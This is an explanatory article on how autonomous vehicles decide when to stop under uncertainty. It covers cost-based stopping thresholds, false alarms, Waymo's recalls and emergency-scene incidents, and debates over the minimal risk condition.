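Even a perfect measure of doubt would not settle when to stop, because that also depends on what a stop costs. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for such choices in 1970. If the chance of an error is $p$ and an error costs $C_{\text{error}}$, then continuing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{error}}$. Stopping costs $C_{\text{stop}}$ for certain. So the system should stop when

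$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose a stop does 10 units of harm, through the delay and the blocked lane, and an error does 10,000. The car should then stop when the chance of error is above 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If the chance is 0.05%, continuing does 5 units of harm on average, so the car should drive on. If the chance is 0.5%, continuing does 50 units on average, so the car should stop even though it is 99.5% sure.

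*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for stopping varies from case to case. If the penalty for blocking a fire station's exit is 100 units instead of 10, the threshold there rises to 1%.

The rule needs the true chance of error, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes can't be known exactly in practice. None of the signals above supplies it. Softmax confidence looks like a probability but can be badly wrong, and distances and reconstruction errors aren't probabilities. Engineers can calibrate a signal by checking how often errors followed each of its values in the past. But at an error rate of 0.1%, they would need about 10,000 comparable cases to see ten errors, and out-of-distribution scenes have few comparable cases.

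*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. This helps when a scene is clearly safe or clearly dangerous. It helps much less with a surfboard, where a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%.

### Why most stops are false alarms

Most of a car's stops will be needless even if it follows Chow's rule perfectly. If it stops 1,000 times right at the 0.1% threshold, it could have kept going without error 999 times. At a 1% chance of error, it could have done so 990 times.

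Real monitors do worse, because errors are rare and even a small false-alarm rate applies to a huge number of ordinary scenes. Let $\pi$ be the share of scenes in which the car would make an error, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the share of ordinary scenes that it flags by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If ten of 100,000 scenes would end in an error, a monitor that catches 90% of errors and flags 1% of ordinary scenes raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the car stops at every alarm, more than 99% of its stops are unnecessary.

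The monitor is still worth having. Without it, ten errors cost 100,000 units. With it, about 1,009 stops cost 10,090 and the one missed error costs 10,000, for a total of 20,090. Under these assumptions, the monitor lowers the total cost as long as it flags fewer than about 9% of ordinary scenes.

The same arithmetic applies to the lidar tests. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, count 87,499 points on strange objects among the 193,879,969 points in STU's public sequences, or about one in 2,200. Catching 95% of them with the three-network ensemble also flags about 72 million normal points, so about one flagged point in 900 is on a strange object. Jiang and colleagues' detector reduces the false points to about 155,000, and roughly a third of its flagged points are correct. Strange objects are presumably much rarer on ordinary streets than in a dataset built around them, so the share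 of false alarms should be higher there. A real car would not stop for one flagged point, but a cluster of false points can produce a false object.

If a car stops because its estimated uncertainty crossed a low threshold, it would most likely have driven through without trouble. The stall shows only that the monitor rated the scene as unusual, or merely hard, not that the driving software would have failed. A company can also change the number of stalls by moving the threshold, without changing how well its networks handle unfamiliar situations.

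### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also halt when nothing in the scene is strange. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper on robots that move through crowds.

A delivery robot half a metre wide might face five people walking towards it, spread evenly across a plaza ten metres wide. The robot forecasts each person's position separately, and the forecasts become less certain further into the future. One second ahead, each person might be anywhere in a strip one metre wide, which leaves one-metre gaps between the strips. Three seconds ahead, the strips are three metres wide and overlap. Every path then crosses a place where somebody might be, so the planner rejects them all and the robot stands still, although a human would walk through.

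*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) recounts the argument that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not be enough to keep a robot from getting stuck in a dense crowd. The paths people would take if the robot were absent may leave no gap wide enough for it. A gap then opens only if people make room, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles cannot count on this.

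Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast the robot and the crowd together. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) writes the joint forecast as

$$P\big(\mathbf{f}^{(R)}, \mathbf{f} \mid \mathbf{z}_{1:t}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{f}^{(R)}$ is the robot's future path, $\mathbf{f}$ stands for the paths of everyone else, and $\mathbf{z}_{1:t}$ is what the robot has observed so far. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, in which the robot edges forward and two people each step slightly aside. The robot begins to follow its part of that combination, observes how people respond, and calculates again.

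Later researchers mostly extended this idea or worked around it. To make the robot move more naturally, the method in the 2017 paper learns the joint forecast from recordings of pedestrians. In *Frozone* (2020), the robot works out where it would be likely to freeze and steers away from that zone. The robot froze less often this way than with existing methods, but according to the paper, it cannot avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

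Relying on people to make room is riskier for a car than for a slow delivery robot. If a pedestrian does not step aside, the robot may bump them, but the car could kill them. Under Chow's rule, a system should stop at a lower level of uncertainty when an error would do more harm, so a robotaxi should freeze more readily than a small robot. Freezing might account for some stalls among the crowds of 4 July 2026, though nobody has shown that it did. Such a stall would be evidence about how a planner handles uncertainty, and could happen without anything outside the training data.

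### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo has described when its cars request help but not how they calculate uncertainty. Waymo's February post explains that remote staff only answer requests, so getting help depends on the car's own signals. If the software confidently mislabels something, that error won't trigger a request. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a car typically drives on once it receives the advice it requested.

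The most specific trigger Waymo has named is a traffic light without power. Waymo explains in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Some cars still sent requests for confirmation, even though their designers had foreseen the situation.

In January 2026 Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was updating its cars to give them more context about regional power cuts. If that context changes how readily a car asks for confirmation, comparing the number of requests before and after the update would be weak evidence of whether the cars had become better at driving through junctions where the traffic lights are out.

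Waymo's statements don't specify whether a confirmation request comes from a learned score, a programmed rule or both. They also don't give the threshold, the false-alarm rate or the number of strange scenes that the system didn't flag as uncertain. Waymo could probably estimate the false-alarm rate from its records by counting how often remote staff approved the car's plan. An approval rate of 999 in 1,000 would mean that most requests resulted from a very cautious threshold, while the requests would usually be worth taking seriously if staff rejected one plan in five.

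## New situations the cars did not recognise

Stall records leave out the cars that misread an unfamiliar scene and drove on.

Suppose two driving systems each meet 100,000 scenes, of which 100 call for a stop. The first system stops at 90 of those 100 and needlessly at 910 others. The second stops at 10 of them and needlessly at 990 others. Both stop 1,000 times, but the first drives on through 10 dangerous scenes and the second through 90, and a count of stalls wouldn't show that difference. Studying only stalls creates a selection effect, because the sample consists mostly of cars that detected a problem and leaves out those that detected nothing.

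Much of the public evidence on the missing cases comes from safety recalls. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. Waymo owns its cars, so in practice it carries out a recall by changing their software or limiting where they drive. A recall covers every vehicle running the affected software, though only a few of them may have made the mistake.

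### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote, the car detected water potentially too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away (FOX 4, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*), and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

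The car had detected the hazard, at least in part, but it did not stop and apparently did not request remote assistance, since the recall report mentions no such request. The report says that on faster roads, Waymo's cars might "slow but not stop" for such water, but it gives no cause. Perhaps the software underestimated the depth because its training data included too few deep floods, which would be a failure of learned behaviour. Or perhaps engineers had set the car to avoid stopping on a fast road unless it detected a hazard with high confidence, which would be a design choice.

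The cars have also made the opposite error with water. FOX 4 describes a Waymo that stalled at what the station calls a puddle on a street in central Austin. Cars that measured depth well and used one threshold everywhere would not stop at a puddle and also drive into a flood, so the software either misjudged the water or applied different thresholds on different roads.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the flood, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reports that Waymo also reviewed other flooded-road scenarios. The final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report. These interim measures probably keep many cars out of floodwater, but they don't make a car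 better at recognising deep water. They rely on forecasts and maps, so they can't help with a flood that nobody predicted.

### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Waymo's cars were already having trouble with freeway closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise the signs closing the ramps and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve "awareness and response to freeway closures". On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones closing off lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area and entered those lanes.

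These make 13 entries, though the report also refers to "other events". The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

The report says that in the Bay Area entries the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second problem can occur even when perception works correctly. Suppose a planner must choose between a gap in the cones and a path close to a merging lorry, and its scoring formula gives the gap a penalty of 5 and the lorry 8. The car will drive through the gap even if it has labelled every cone correctly. Fixing this would take a penalty above 8 for entering a closure rather than a better detector.

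The report doesn't specify whether any of the cars requested help. The cars in Phoenix had not recognised the signs, so the signs would not have triggered a request. One of Waymo's later changes made more remote assistance available to cars already in a construction zone.

All 13 entries happened on three dates. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misreads a closure, others that arrive later may do the same. The entries could therefore involve as few as three closures, so they are weaker evidence about the range of closures the cars misread than 13 separate failures would be. They also suggest that a single misread closure can put several cars among road workers.

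Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority than other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

### The entries after the repair

Cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the next recall report, which lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

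These are presumably the three cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes that incident and another on Highway 280, where a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the second incident came a day later and that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

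The manoeuvre on Highway 280 is called a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to make room for work on the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway. A driver can respond safely to an unfamiliar scene without understanding it, sometimes just by noticing that something is odd and that the police seem to be in charge. Waymo's car presumably detected the patrol cars as vehicles, since it tried to get round them, but there is no public account of what else it recognised.

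The incidents on Highways 101 and 280 led to California's freeway ban of 11 November and Waymo's pause in its other markets. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the Highway 101 incident occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

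On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy for the closed lanes, so it kept the cars off freeways. According to the recall report, as quoted by Wilkins, the software was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the failure could again have been in perception, planning or both. Wilkins doesn't mention any request for help.

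### When the officer disappears from view

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction. Waymo said the car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. Neither article mentions a request for remote assistance.

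A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing bus assumes that the officer is still there and that the last signal still applies. A driving system needs some form of memory to do the same. If its planner uses only what the sensors detect now, it loses the officer's instruction when the bus blocks the view, and the car goes back to following the traffic light. Waymo hasn't said whether its software failed this way, but the account suggests that the car recognised an unusual scene and then lost track of it.

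Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal record of a similar crash in Austin in May 2026. A Waymo stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, then drove in and hit a passenger car. Nobody has shown that this is the collision behind the recall. In California's data, a brief stop like this would count as ordinary yielding, if at all, even though the car's mistake was to start moving again.

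### Fewer missed dangers or fewer stalls

Waymo could prevent some of these errors by making its cars stop at a lower level of doubt, but they would then stall more often. Suppose a monitor gives every scene a danger score. In ordinary scenes the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In scenes that call for a stop, they follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. If the car stops whenever the score is above a threshold $T$, then

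$$\text{share of dangerous scenes missed} = \Phi(T-d)$$

$$\text{share of ordinary scenes stopped} = 1-\Phi(T)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the unshifted curve that lies below $x$. The gap $d$ measures how well the monitor recognises danger. The table applies this to 100,000 scenes, of which 100 call for a stop.

| Threshold $T$ | Needless stops | Dangers missed, weak recognition ($d=2$) | Dangers missed, strong recognition ($d=4$) |
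|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 84 | 16 |
| 2 | 2,273 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 15,850 | 16 | about 0 |

If the monitor is weak at recognising new situations, the company can cut missed dangers from 84 to 16 only by accepting more than 100 times as many needless stops. A stronger monitor achieves the same cut with no extra stops. It can also reduce both errors at once. At a threshold of 3.5, it misses 31 dangers and makes 23 needless stops, while the weaker monitor at a threshold of 3 misses 84 dangers and makes 135 needless stops.

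The numbers are invented, but the trade-off applies to any score of this kind, and also to San Antonio, where the car had detected the water. Waymo could program its cars to stop for all water that might be too deep, but they would then stall at more puddles unless they also became better at judging depth. Keeping cars off certain roads reduces both errors, but it also means giving up trips on those roads.

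### Poor generalisation or an incomplete repair

The entries in October and November show that the June repair did not solve the problem. It is harder to say whether the cars had failed to generalise from the earlier closures.

Waymo could find out by running the software from early November on the sensor recordings from April and May, which it presumably has. If the software still drove into those closures, the repair had failed even on the cases that prompted it. If it handled them correctly but failed on the new ones, it had learned the old closures without learning to recognise closures in general.

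The public descriptions don't settle the question. Cars drove between cones in May and into coned-off lanes in November, but these may not have been the same mistake. Two closures that look alike to a person can differ in the spacing of the cones, the lighting or the position of the work vehicles, and any of these might matter to a network. The planner's priorities could also have been wrong both times. The stated aim of the 6 November update was to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so its failure three days later is even weaker evidence about whether they had become better at recognising one.

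Waymo's cars made 13 known entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The count fell only slightly, though the fleet was about a sixth larger by the autumn. The two recalls may define an entry differently, and an outsider can't tell how much the June repair helped without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances" and says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. In June it told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In November it called the recalls standard steps in refining its technology as it expands into more complex driving environments. The failures may well be unusual in that Waymo's cars probably pass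 most closures without trouble, but closing a lane with cones is routine on a freeway. Paoletto reports that Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides there in November 2025. If the cars still misread such closures after that much practice and a targeted repair, poor generalisation is probably part of the explanation.

Federal investigators are also examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a bus started moving again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the recall remedy.

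To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A low number of stalls would not be such evidence, but a record of how the cars behaved at known closures could be. If the true chance of entering a closure were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing $n$ independent closures without an entry would be

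$$(1-0.001)^n$$

Waymo would need a clean record at roughly 3,000 different closures to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in that many closures would be about 5%. A hundred cars passing the same cones would add little more evidence than one car, because they all run the same software.

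## Stopping as the fallback, and what it costs

Stopping usually lowers the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. A car can also hurt somebody while moving to a safer stopping place.

### What the standard requires

The industry takes most of its vocabulary from *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, a person supervises the system constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must also handle the fallback itself. Researchers generally class Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4.

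Under J3016, a fallback ends in a stable stop called a minimal risk condition. This is called for when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its operational design domain. A Level 4 system must reach the condition by itself, but the standard doesn't specify where. The car may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes or return to its depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

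The standard uses a different term, *failure mitigation strategy*, for a stop the vehicle makes after something has completely disabled the driving system. Two cars could therefore be stopped in the same lane with their hazard lights on, though only one would be in a minimal risk condition.

SAE International gives two triggers for the minimal risk condition: a failure, or the car leaving its domain. It is unclear whether the term also covers a working car that stops on an ordinary street to request guidance, since neither trigger applies. Tandon and colleagues define the condition more broadly, as the response "whenever uncertainty arises".

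### In the lane, at the side or further on

Stopping in the lane requires the least from a damaged system, but the drivers behind may not expect it. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels about 21 metres before braking. If both cars then brake equally hard, they collide if the gap between them was shorter than that. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The strategy was unsafe under that study's assumptions. They argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

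Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to find a clear space and cross to it, which requires working sensors. Driving on slowly can get the car to an even better place, such as a car park, but it means a longer drive with a system that may be faulty. J3016 allows this "limp-home mode" and lets a car briefly leave its operational design domain during a fallback.

The best choice depends on how well the car can still drive. Suppose an error on the way to a stopping place does 10,000 units of harm, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, while standing in the lane does 200 units, at the roadside 20 and in a car park none. With undamaged sensors, the chance of an error is 0.5% while pulling over and 1% on the way to the car park. With damaged sensors, the chances are 3% and 6%.

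| Fallback | Expected harm, healthy sensors | Expected harm, damaged sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 200 | 200 |
| Pull over | 20 + 50 = 70 | 20 + 300 = 320 |
| Drive slowly to a car park | 100 | 600 |

The undamaged car should pull over and the damaged one should stay where it is. These figures are invented, and a real car would have to estimate the actual values in a second or two, perhaps with the sensors that have just failed.

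### Getting out of a stopped state

Most research on fallbacks covers only what happens until the car stops. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines what happens afterward. It considers private cars, not robotaxis, and lists nearly 30 reasons for a fallback, including flash ice, a dead spot in radio coverage and passenger interference.

In their analysis, a stop in a motorway lane needs the most urgent attention because the other traffic is moving so fast. A stop in a city lane is less dangerous, since the difference in speed is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop. Moving the car again also has risks. The remote operator may lose the connection halfway and leave the car in a worse position, and drivers who have got used to going round it may not expect it to move.

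Kröger and Brettin quote a European Union rule that a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. An international standard from 2024 always requires human interaction before the car resumes. Under Swiss rules, if the driving system can't leave this condition on its own, only a driver on the spot may move the car. These rules keep a car from driving off with an undetected fault, but they also make some stops longer.

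Kröger and Brettin used trees of yes-or-no questions to trace where a stop might lead for five of the causes, in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. The car reached a safe stop in most cases, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many sequences ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The trees show possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

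Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest keeping cars off any road where a fallback would lead to that choice, even if the cars can normally drive there. For a robotaxi company, that could mean giving up some bridges and tunnels without a shoulder. They add that fleets have a further problem because a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for several.

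### The crash record as the case for caution

Despite these problems, cautious driving has an impressive safety record. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
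| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The benchmarks come from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the other two benchmarks for underreporting.

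An independent study also favours Waymo. In *Rise of the machines*, a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with the federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

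Neither comparison isolates the effect of stopping when in doubt, because the human benchmarks also include drivers who drink or look at their phones. The closest thing to a test is the rate of rear-end collisions, which unexpected stops should cause. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, though the margin of error runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. In Waymo's own data, rear-end crashes with injuries were 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions.

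So stopping doesn't seem to have made rear-end collisions more common than for human drivers. The smaller improvement could mean that some stops surprise the driver behind, or that Waymo can't control how other people drive. In 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was already stopped, but that count includes cars waiting at red lights.

The record also leaves out some of the harm a stalled car can do. Waymo counts only crashes in which its own car made contact, to match the way police record them. The comparison therefore omits a crash in which a driver swerves round a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, as well as any delay the stalled car causes to an ambulance.

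A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the good that the average stop can do. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, or one fewer per 323,000 miles. Hubbard calculated a rate of one remotely assisted stop per 206 miles in California. At that rate, there are roughly 1,600 assisted stops for each injury crash avoided. Even if stopping accounted for the whole reduction in crashes, it would be worthwhile only if 1,600 such stops did less harm than one injury crash. They may well do less, since many are probably short waits in ordinary traffic, but the few that happen in very bad places could do far more harm than the average stop.

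### Two stops in Austin

One such stop followed a mass shooting on Sixth Street in Austin on 1 March 2026. The shooting left three people dead and 14 in hospital, according to Tandon and colleagues. A driverless Waymo stood in Nueces Street while emergency crews tried to get through. Natario (2026), in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*, describes a bystander's recording in which an ambulance turns round and a police officer gets into the car and tells Waymo's remote operator that it has to move.

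The officer took about two minutes to move the car, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, and five city council members called the obstruction "unacceptable". But the ambulance service's spokesperson said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance and had not significantly affected patient care.

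According to CarPro, Waymo said the car was on its way to pick up a passenger when it found the road blocked, and that it began a U-turn, came across emergency vehicles and yielded to them. If that is right, the car was following a sensible rule, to stop for emergency vehicles, rather than carrying out a fallback. But it stopped in a position that put it in their way. Most human drivers would have finished the turn or squeezed over to the side. Tandon and colleagues treat the case as a fallback stop, but the video can't show what state the software was in.

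Austin already had a system meant to keep robotaxis away from such scenes. The city's emergency dispatch software automatically sends an email about each emergency, and the city expects companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. The Austin Chronicle reports a complaint that the zone had been "significantly smaller" than that. It also quotes police lieutenant William White as saying that the cars were obeying traffic signals more than officers' directions. Driverless cars had blocked traffic and ignored police in Austin before the shooting, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

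The obstruction was short partly because the officer could use the car's steering wheel. Bryant Walker Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to US senators, argues that emergency crews should always have some way to drive a robotaxi by hand. Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, points out that a firefighter in bulky gloves may be unable to use a phone and may not hear a remote agent over the noise at the scene.

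In the other Austin case, several robotaxis pulled over because of a severe storm, which is a standard fallback. Some of them partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp, and police officers had to move them. Tandon and colleagues date the storm to 2024, though the local news report they cite is from 2025. They add that the parked cars limited how far ahead human drivers could see. By stopping, the cars may have lowered their own risk of a crash while raising it for everyone else on the ramp.

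### The Cruise car that pulled over

A fallback did far more harm in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath and dragged them about 20 feet.

The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as an impact to the side of the car, as Cruise acknowledged when it recalled its fleet the following month. Clearing the lane is often the right response to a side impact from another vehicle, but with a person under the car, the only acceptable response was to stay still.

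The earlier numbers show how much depends on this one judgement. Moving from the lane to the roadside saves 180 units of harm. If $q$ is the chance that somebody is under the car, and dragging a person does 10,000 units, then pulling over is worthwhile only if

$$q < \frac{180}{10{,}000} = 1.8\%$$

After a collision with a pedestrian, $q$ is far above that. But the software had misidentified the type of crash, so it had no basis for taking the possibility into account. A fallback that relies on the car's interpretation of the scene can be no more reliable than that interpretation, which is especially likely to be wrong in a crash.

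Tandon and colleagues blame the car's sudden stop for the extra harm, but the dragging happened because the car moved again. Smith expected every company to respond to the case by giving its cars a way to see or hear what was underneath them. Waymo's cars have since killed a cat and a dog, in circumstances that suggest to Smith that Waymo didn't do this.

Cruise at first showed regulators a video of the human driver's collision without mentioning the dragging. It ended its driverless service that October and later paid a criminal fine.

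### What the incidents have in common

Tandon and colleagues collect 11 such incidents, including the three above, and sort them by whether perception, planning or control needs improvement. They conclude that stopping is no substitute for understanding people in authority. A system in one study they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Tandon and colleagues want the car to estimate its confidence in both what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to give it, and to use both estimates in planning.

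Their collection can't show how often stopping does harm, and they acknowledge that it is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently. One entry is about a food delivery robot. In several others, vehicles moved when they should have stayed put. Some drove through emergency scenes, and one drove away from the police. So the cases support improving how vehicles judge when to stop, which in some places would mean stopping more.

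### Why one threshold cannot fit every street

Chow's rule can allow for some of this, since the threshold rises with the cost of a stop. With 10 units for a stop and 10,000 for an error, the threshold was 0.1%. The cost of a stop could rise to 200 units in several ways:

- **Place.** A five-minute stop that does 2 units of harm a minute on a quiet street might do 40 a minute on the route to a hospital.
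- **Duration.** The quiet-street stop also reaches 200 units if the car stays there for 100 minutes.
- **Other stopped cars.** The first stalled car may leave a gap that an ambulance can use, and the second may close it.

The threshold then becomes

$$\frac{200}{10{,}000} = 2\%$$

Suppose the chance of an error is 1%, so that driving on does 100 units of harm on average. The car should then stop on the quiet street, where stopping does only 10 units of harm, but drive on along the hospital route, where stopping does 200. If a company uses one threshold everywhere, its car will stop in both places or in neither, and will be wrong in one of them.

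The threshold shouldn't rise near every emergency either, because an error there could also do more harm. The street outside a shooting, for example, may be full of people on foot. If the harm from a stop and the harm from an error both rise twentyfold, the threshold goes back to 0.1%. Often the best option is a third one, such as creeping forward to a driveway.

The car can't measure most of these harms with its own sensors. It may have no information about an ambulance two streets away, five other robotaxis stopped round the corner or a half-hour wait for help. The company can know some of this, so the threshold would ideally depend on information from the whole fleet and from the city.

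Companies may also have an incentive to set the threshold for stopping too low, because they are likely to pay for a crash, while the burden of a stall falls mostly on other road users and the emergency services. Smith makes a related point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles.

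### Should there be a minimum standard?

Smith has argued for years that the definition of the minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith distinguished the condition a driving system can attain from the one people should expect of it. The expected condition depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but makes no allowance for weaknesses in the driving system itself.

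If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. If a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may still be the safest thing it can do. But Smith would count this as a failure of the driving system, because the vehicle could move and the shoulder was free. The minimum expectation is therefore a stop outside the active traffic lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

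Smith argues that Level 4 loses its meaning unless the minimal risk condition has a minimum standard. If the condition is whatever a system can manage, then any system that can brake to a halt always reaches it, and so qualifies as Level 4. Yet a car that can only stop in its lane when the human doesn't take over has long been the standard example of Level 3. Smith concedes that it can be hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

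In Smith's view, a robotaxi that waits for remote help is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3. Smith said at the time of writing that it wasn't clear which Waymo's cars do.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further, suggesting that a car that requests help may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. Neither Level 2 nor Level 3 fits well, because both need a person who can take over the driving, and remote agents generally don't do that, according to a report from Senator Markey's office. So a paused robotaxi may fall short of Level 4 while also lacking the person that a lower level requires.

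The industry has two main replies. One is that the right stop depends on the circumstances. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) takes this approach, as does J3016, which explicitly allows stops in the travel path. The other is that a strict rule could make a damaged car cross lanes it can't see. But Smith's proposal wouldn't require that. The car should still do the safest thing it can, and the company would have to accept that the result was a failure.

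The other reply is that the driving system stays in charge throughout. Waymo says its cars can reject the advice they receive. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the company, says remote staff give guidance in ambiguous situations and have done so for some time. This is a good answer to the claim that remote workers secretly drive the cars, but it doesn't establish that a live traffic lane is a safe place to wait. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, accepts that asking for help is a useful feature, but asks what happens if the system can't stay acceptably safe until the help arrives.

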